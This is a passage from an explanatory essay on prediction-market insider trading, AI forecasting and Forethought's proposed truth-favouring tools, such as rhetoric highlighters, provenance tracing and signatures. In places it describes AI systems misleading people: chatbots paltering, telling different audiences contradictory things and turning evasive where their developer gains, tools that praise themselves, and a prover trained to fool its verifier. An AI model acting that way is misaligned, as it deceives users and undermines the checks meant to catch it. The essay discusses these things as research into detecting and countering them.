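Insider trading moves prices towards the truth, but the insider profits at other traders' expense. Prosecutors charged a soldier with turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro (Tupikova, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, 2026). In September an employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faced charges over bets on the firm's audit clients (Tupikova, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*, 2026). Polymarket's main rival, Kalshi, looked into a handful of small bets that correctly named the next White House press secretary (ABC 10 News, *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary*, 2026).

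Insider bets also inform people the insider never meant to help, because the price is public. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, warns that such bets broadcast secrets to the world, and an enemy can read the odds of an attack as easily as a journalist can. Honest traders may also quit if they expect to lose to insiders, leaving fewer people to correct a manipulated price.

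AI could replace some of them. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the investing app Public began letting customers use AI agents to trade on real-world events in September 2026. If an AI could do the $5,000 of research in the earlier example for $5, a trader would recover the cost with 50 contracts instead of 50,000. Correcting a false price could then pay even in small markets, where human experts have too little to gain.

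That depends on AI traders forming their own view. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, manipulation can last because traders treat the price as information, and an AI that starts from the current price could make the same mistake. Thousands of agents built on one model may also share its errors. Growth in trading doesn't necessarily protect political markets either. Trading on Kalshi and Polymarket doubled between May and July 2026, but *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) attributes most of the increase to sports.

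### Questions that resolve late or never

Scoring rules and markets reward honesty only once someone can observe the outcome. At 5% interest, a $100 penalty due in thirty years costs a forecaster only about $23 today, while an alarming forecast attracts attention immediately.

Many political questions never resolve. For example, voters may want to know whether electing Democrats would hurt the economy. A market can pay out on whether the economy is bad after the Democrats win, but a bad economy may be the reason they won. Alexander points out that AI forecasters can answer such questions without an observable outcome. But without one, nobody can penalise them for a wrong answer, so a deployer who slants these answers takes little risk.

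The Forecasting Research Institute is exploring whether Freeciv, a strategy game, can substitute for real policy in testing answers to causal questions. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the result differs, so causal questions have known answers. It is not yet known whether skill at answering them in a game carries over to real policy.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

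A published forecast can affect the event it describes. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if a widely trusted forecaster says 20%. If the forecaster says 95% instead, depositors withdraw their money and the chance rises to 95%.

Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected Brier penalty is 0.16 for the first (0.2 × 0.8) and about 0.05 for the second (0.95 × 0.05). The forecast that ruins the bank therefore gets the better score. Conversely, a warning about an epidemic may lead people to take precautions that make the warning look wrong. Forecasters with large audiences, which could soon include popular chatbots, therefore need checks other than their scores.

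### Accurate forecasts for liars

Scoring rules don't cover what people do with forecasts they keep private. A company can pay for an accurate estimate of its product's risks and tell the public something else. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, whereas anyone can now ask an AI. Several companies offer conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if someone took a particular step. AI was significantly worse at these when the institute tested it in about 2025, though the experts Alexander consulted expect gradual improvement.

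A manipulator could use AI forecasting tools to estimate how likely a rumour is to be checked before an election, or which voters would believe it. In the earlier model, a liar gains 10 if nobody checks the lie and loses 40 if someone does, so lying is worthwhile only when the chance of a check is below 20%. Suppose the chance is 5% on half of all occasions and 35% on the other half. A liar who can't tell which kind he faces gains an average of 7.5 on the first and loses an average of 7.5 on the second, so he gains nothing overall. With an accurate forecast, he lies only when the chance is 5%, and gains an average of 7.5 each time.

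Fact-checkers can use the same forecasts to find the occasions they would otherwise neglect. If they spread the same number of checks so that every occasion had a 20% chance of being checked, the liar's expected gain would fall back to zero.

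## Plans to build truth-favouring tools

Better forecasts can help liars as well as fact-checkers, so some researchers have proposed tools and rules meant to favour truth. Lukas Finnveden set out a programme in a 2024 essay for Forethought, calling for AI that is much better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. Forethought later added designs for specific tools.

### Experiments, tests and rules

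Finnveden wants researchers to find out which kinds of argument lead people to the truth and which mislead them. In one proposed study, people would forecast events up to a year ahead with an AI's help, and a team would try to make the AI as subtly misleading as possible. If people made terrible forecasts without noticing, the same deception would presumably work on long-range forecasts, which nobody can check in time. He considers studies with people urgent because researchers can't make people forget past events, whereas they can test an AI on those events by hiding later data from it.

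He also wants independent evaluators to publish reports on popular chatbots. These would give the shares of a chatbot's statements that are clearly true, debatable and clearly false. They would also cover whether it gives different audiences contradictory answers and whether it becomes evasive on subjects where its developer has something to gain.

Another of his measures is whether people get better or worse at answering questions about a topic after discussing it with the chatbot. If people correctly answer 6 of 10 questions about a drug's risks without help, but only 5 after talking to the manufacturer's chatbot, the chatbot has misled them, even if every sentence was accurate. This measure could catch such paltering, which a truth constraint misses.

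Finnveden's third suggestion is legislation. One law would ban paying other companies to make their AI favour you. Another would stop an AI from systematically telling different audiences directly contradictory things. Finnveden's earlier list, *Project ideas*, proposes similar rules for chatbots that political campaigns pay for. These chatbots would have to cite a source for every claim and take the same positions with every voter.

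Under such a rule, a chatbot could not tell farmers that a candidate will raise subsidies and city voters that she will cut them. But it could tell farmers about the time she voted for a subsidy and city voters about the time she voted against one, since both are true. It could also tell everyone the same lie. A law against blatant falsehoods would prohibit that, but Finnveden warns that such a law could be used to push political agendas.

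### Five sketches from Forethought

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools:

- Notes on misleading content anywhere on the internet, modelled on Community Notes.
- Software that highlights misleading rhetoric as people read or write.
- Track records for public figures, covering their factual claims, predictions and promises.
- Tests of AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation. One would swap the organisations named in a question and see whether the answer changes.
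- Provenance tracing, which follows a claim back to the evidence it came from.

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from speakers changing how they behave. It contrasts two patterns that can each sustain themselves in a society. In one, people seldom lie in public, so a suspected lie is worth investigating. In the other, lying is so common that hardly anyone is penalised for it.

The earlier model of lying shows how. In its example, a lie was worth telling only if the chance of a check was below 20%. Suppose checkers can examine 100 suspect claims a month. If there are 250, the chance of a check is 40%, so lying isn't worth it and the number stays low. If there are 2,000, the chance is 5%, so lying is worth it and the number stays high. In the second case, a tool that let checkers examine 500 claims a month would raise the chance to 25%. Lying would no longer be worth it, and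 as the number of lies fell, the chance of a check would rise further.

### Highlighting misleading rhetoric

Forethought's rhetoric highlighter would work in five steps:

1. Split a text into the claims it makes or implies.
2. Fetch the relevant passages from the works it cites, along with other background.
3. Look for particular problems, such as selective quotation, misleading statistics, logical fallacies and emotive wording.
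4. Estimate how serious each problem is.
5. Underline those most worth the reader's attention, each with a one-line explanation and a link to the source.

Suppose an article states that 12 patients died in a drug trial. The software looks up the trial and finds 12 deaths among 2,000 patients who took the drug and 13 among 2,000 who took a placebo. It underlines the sentence and shows both figures. The statement would pass a fact-check, but the reader can now see that it misleads.

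This kind of flag favours truth because it depends on what the trial found. A flag for emotive wording would mark "This water will poison your children" whether or not the water contains lead. Flagging emotive wording on both sides might still help truth by giving evidence more influence, but software that flagged only emotive wording would miss the inaccurate factual claims that chatbots made in the earlier experiments.

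Designers would also have to decide what counts as manipulation. Jones and Bergen suggest there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, so the choice of what to flag could be biased.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose one sentence in twenty is misleading, and the software flags 90% of misleading sentences and 5% of fair ones. On a page of 20 sentences, it would average 0.9 correct flags and 0.95 wrong ones. Readers would soon ignore the flags unless the last two steps removed most of the wrong ones.

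Forethought also estimates the cost. In an hour, someone might read 30 pages of 20 sentences each. If each sentence needs five requests to an LLM, and each request uses 1,000 tokens (the pieces of words that AI companies charge for), that hour of reading would use 3 million tokens. At 2025 prices, that would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars.

Readers of the same text can share this cost. At $1 a page, using the software on an article with 10,000 readers costs a hundredth of a cent per page for each reader. A private conversation with a chatbot has only one reader, so the software costs the most per reader in the conversations where chatbots try to persuade people.

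A manipulator could also run a draft through the highlighter and reword it until no flags appear. Forethought expects politicians to adopt subtler language in response, but thinks removing the crudest rhetoric would still be a large gain.

### Tracing a claim to its source

Provenance tracing would also begin by splitting documents into separate claims. The software would follow each claim's citations back to the original data or witness, and estimate the likely source where a document cites nothing. It would then score the reliability of every link, accounting for conflicts of interest and circular citations. A public database would store the results so that people could object to them and other tools could use them.

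The method would help most against copied falsehoods. Suppose a chatbot finds the same claim on 20 websites, and tracing shows that 18 of them copied it from one of the other two. The chatbot then has at most two independent sources, so a propaganda network would gain little by republishing a story a hundred times.

Mistakes can accumulate along a chain of links. If the software interprets each link correctly 95% of the time, it gets a chain of five entirely right only 77% of the time. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to building such a system, but thinks it may be useful only once it covers a great deal, which makes it hard to start.

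### Why a signature is hard to forge

Forethought argues that provenance is hard to fake. That is most convincing when the source has signed what it published. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can readily produce but that anyone can check. A toy version of RSA, a long-established method, works like this:

1. A newspaper picks two secret prime numbers, 2 and 11. It publishes their product, 22, together with the number 3. It also works out a secret number, 7, which has the property that 3 × 7 is one more than a multiple of (2 − 1) × (11 − 1).
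2. Software reduces an article to a short number called its fingerprint, here 6. Even a small change to the article would almost certainly change a real fingerprint.
3. The newspaper raises 6 to the power of 7, divides by 22 and keeps the remainder, 8. This is the signature.
4. A reader's software cubes 8 to get 512 and divides by 22. The remainder is 6, which matches the fingerprint, so the signature is valid.

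If someone changes the article and its fingerprint becomes 9, the old signature no longer matches. A forger needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 22. He can try every number in this small example, but not with real keys, which use products of more than 600 digits. He could calculate the secret number if he knew the two primes, but no published method can recover them from such a large product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

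That protection depends on certain mathematical problems staying hard, and AI has begun to solve some of them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack can recover secret keys from a weaker version of HAWK in a few hours, which lets the attacker sign any message. The attack did not affect any system in use.

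In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not disclosed whether digital signatures are affected. They see no immediate threat, and the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers don't share the weaknesses. The US National Security Agency has urged a faster move to quantum-resistant methods (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). Signatures should therefore remain useful if publishers switch in time.

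### Origin without truth

A valid signature shows that someone with the newspaper's key signed exactly that text, but not that the text is true. A ministry can sign a lie, a camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene, and a thief can sign with a stolen key.

Signatures still help honest people more than dishonest ones. A liar can't forge a statement from a publisher that signs its work. He also can't easily disown a lie he signed himself, so if he has a reputation to lose, getting caught harms him more.

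A missing signature can also be evidence that a photograph is fake, depending on how many honest people sign. Suppose 900 of 1,000 photographs are genuine and 100 are fakes that nobody can sign convincingly. If 10% of the genuine ones are signed, fakes make up 11% of the unsigned photographs, up from 10% of all photographs. If 95% are signed, fakes make up 69%. This is another case of Milgrom's unravelling, and it harms witnesses who need to stay anonymous, because people will distrust their genuine photographs too.

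In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, an approach he calls defensive acceleration. He distinguished cyber defence, where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is, from information defence, where they may disagree. For information defence, he favoured tools such as Community Notes and prediction markets, which don't let one central authority decide what is true.

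Signatures are mostly cyber defence, since everyone can agree that a forged signature is an attack. Highlighting rhetoric is information defence, and people will disagree about what to flag. Defending people against persuasion doesn't always favour truth, because it can protect a false belief from a sound argument.

### Why persuasion might outrun defence

Pessimists argue that persuaders learn faster than defenders because it takes less time to see whether a message worked than to find out whether it was true.

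*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) used this difference to argue that the balance might shift heavily towards persuasion. People do learn to recognise old tricks, Kokotajlo wrote, but AI systems can learn constantly from a whole population, while earlier propagandists had slower and less reliable evidence of what worked. He also doubted that true beliefs would prevail if every side had powerful argument-making software, because decades of better internet tools didn't seem to him to have had that effect. He added that the largest ideologies would have the most money and data for improving their tools.

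Beth Barnes, who had worked on AI debate with Christiano, took a similar view in 2021. She warned of a point of no return, after which whoever controlled the most persuasive systems could take over any effort to certify honest ones.

However, Kokotajlo expected defences to improve too, leaving an overall shift that "isn't huge", and Barnes thought truthful assistants could protect people who adopted them early enough.

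The political experiments support part of Kokotajlo and Barnes's case, since chatbots were more persuasive than elite debaters. But Kokotajlo expected persuaders to gain from detailed data about their targets, and personalisation added little. Barnes worried about AI companions that people become attached to over months, which the eight-week trial of covert persuasion didn't test.

*A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025) describes how false beliefs could survive even if accurate AI exists. In its scenario, set in 2028, most people use an AI that shares their politics. The most accurate AI is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and few people care that evaluations show it is the best.

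At first its supporters win bets against everyone else. Then all the AIs come to agree on precise facts about the near future, while the less accurate ones develop worldviews that no bet can test. Their users are well informed about the near future but remain wrong about larger questions. The story is speculative fiction, so it can't show that this is likely, but it does illustrate a real weakness in relying on track records, which penalise only errors that someone can eventually observe.

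### Early advantages that compound

Forethought thinks that AI could make people's understanding of the world much better or much worse, and that early advantages will compound. People with good information and tools find it easier to recognise which new tools are worth having than people with bad ones do. AI adds another feedback loop because developers train new models partly on what older models wrote.

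If a one-point lead grew by 20% a year, it would exceed 6 points after ten years, and a one-point deficit would grow just as fast. Real societies also correct themselves, because distorting what people believe has always taken willing helpers, and people who lose trust in their sources look for new ways to check them. Forethought worries that AI can replace the helpers and that people adapt too slowly.

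The argument depends on which process is faster, and nobody has measured either. Forethought's examples, such as the Scientific Revolution and the isolation that cults impose on members, show that beliefs can reinforce themselves, but not how large an early advantage must be to last.

### Research that also teaches manipulators

Anyone who learns how to lead people to the truth also learns how to mislead them. This risk is explicit in a proposal by Tom Davidson, cited in Finnveden's essay, to train AI systems to manipulate people, see which techniques they use and learn to detect those techniques. Anyone who stole or copied such a model could use it to manipulate people.

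One reply is that manipulators can already find out easily what works, so defenders learn more from the research than manipulators do. Researchers can also release a detector and keep the manipulative model private. And some findings are of little use to a liar. For example, all he can learn from the experiment with a truth constraint is to leave the constraint out.

The reply is weaker for research that produces a list of effective tricks. A detector also carries some risk, since a manipulator with unlimited access can practise against it, as the sneaky prover was trained against its verifier.

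### Safeguards that a deployer can leave out

People who use AI to manipulate others won't add a truth constraint, sign their messages or cite their sources. Rules for campaign chatbots may bind a registered party but will have little effect on an anonymous group abroad.

The best response is to give readers the safeguard. A browser highlighter works on every page they open, even if the author objects. Provenance-tracing tools can treat a chatbot that cites no sources as a weak source, which gives developers a reason to make it cite sources.

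A user still has to install the tool, and Forethought accepts that most people won't care enough to look for one. It suggests building such tools into browsers and social media, or giving them to experts whom others rely on, much as the public benefits from weather satellites without reading their data. A tool built into a platform reaches more people, but the platform's owner can change it or switch it off, as X could with its note writer.

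### Trust in the wrong tool

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* identifies two dangers as the largest. The first is epistemic misalignment, in which a powerful tool steers people towards something other than the truth in ways they don't notice. This can happen without bad intent, for example if developers use RLHF to reward an AI for explanations that merely feel enlightening. The second is trust lock-in, in which people rely on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust and stay with it, perhaps because it praises itself and disparages its rivals.

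The dangers are worse together because a misaligned tool that answers everyday questions correctly will earn trust, and its users will have no obvious reason to stop using it when it misleads them on questions they can't check.

Forethought's main reply is to let outsiders examine how tools work and measure what they do. It also argues for getting good tools into use early, because if careful developers hold back, a careless one will gain the advantage of being first. Finnveden adds that people may agree to trust a method more readily before they know which of their opinions it will contradict.

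Audits should work well for forecasting or checking quotations, where auditors can compare the tool's answers with ground truth. They offer less protection in philosophy or long-term policy, where auditors may share the tool's mistakes, and Forethought doesn't claim to have a solution for these areas. Publishing an audit also isn't enough if users ignore it, as Gooen's story illustrates, so audits may have more effect by influencing which tools governments, schools and companies choose.

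### When computing power is enough

AI increasingly designs and programs software, and Forethought expects that anyone with enough computing power will eventually be able to build strong tools quickly. Building a good misinformation tracker now takes editorial judgment and expert knowledge. Forethought thinks responsible people tend to have more of both, an advantage that automation would remove.

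In reply, Forethought proposes starting early, getting governments, large charities and AI companies interested in paying for good tools, and having smaller groups with better incentives evaluate the results. Public evaluation may cost much less than building a rival product.

The objection is weaker where a tool's answers can be checked against the truth. Whatever its motives, a group that spends heavily on an automated forecaster can win forecasting contests only if the forecaster is accurate. For a tool that judges political arguments, more computing power may only make the owner's preferred verdict more convincing. Computing power is also expensive, so automation may help rich organisations more than honest or dishonest people in general.

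### What exists in late 2026

| Proposal | Progress |
|---|---|
| Experiments on what leads people to the truth | Several, including trials in which chatbots argued for both true and false answers |
| Independent tests of truthfulness | Audits of particular subjects, such as Russian propaganda |
| Rules against contradictory campaign messages | Still a proposal |
| Notes on misleading content | In use on several platforms, with AI writers on X, but not across the web |
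| Rhetoric highlighting | Early software for assessing text, without a convenient reading tool |
| Track records for public figures | Early prototypes |
| Provenance tracing | Some cameras sign their photographs, but the full system is still a sketch |

The entries for highlighting and track records follow Forethought's account of December 2025, and developers may have produced better versions since. Forethought is fairly confident that developers could build several very useful tools with current models but haven't. It now sees lack of investment in development as a larger obstacle than it was two years earlier.

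Once the software works, researchers would still need to test whether it favours truth. They could show people articles that argue for true and false claims, and give a random half of them a highlighter. Suppose that without it, the articles raise belief in true claims by 10 points and in false ones by 8, a truth advantage of 2 points. If the highlighter changes these figures to 9 and 3, the advantage grows to 6. If it changes them to 6 and 4, the advantage is still 2, and the tool has only made readers more sceptical of true and false claims alike.
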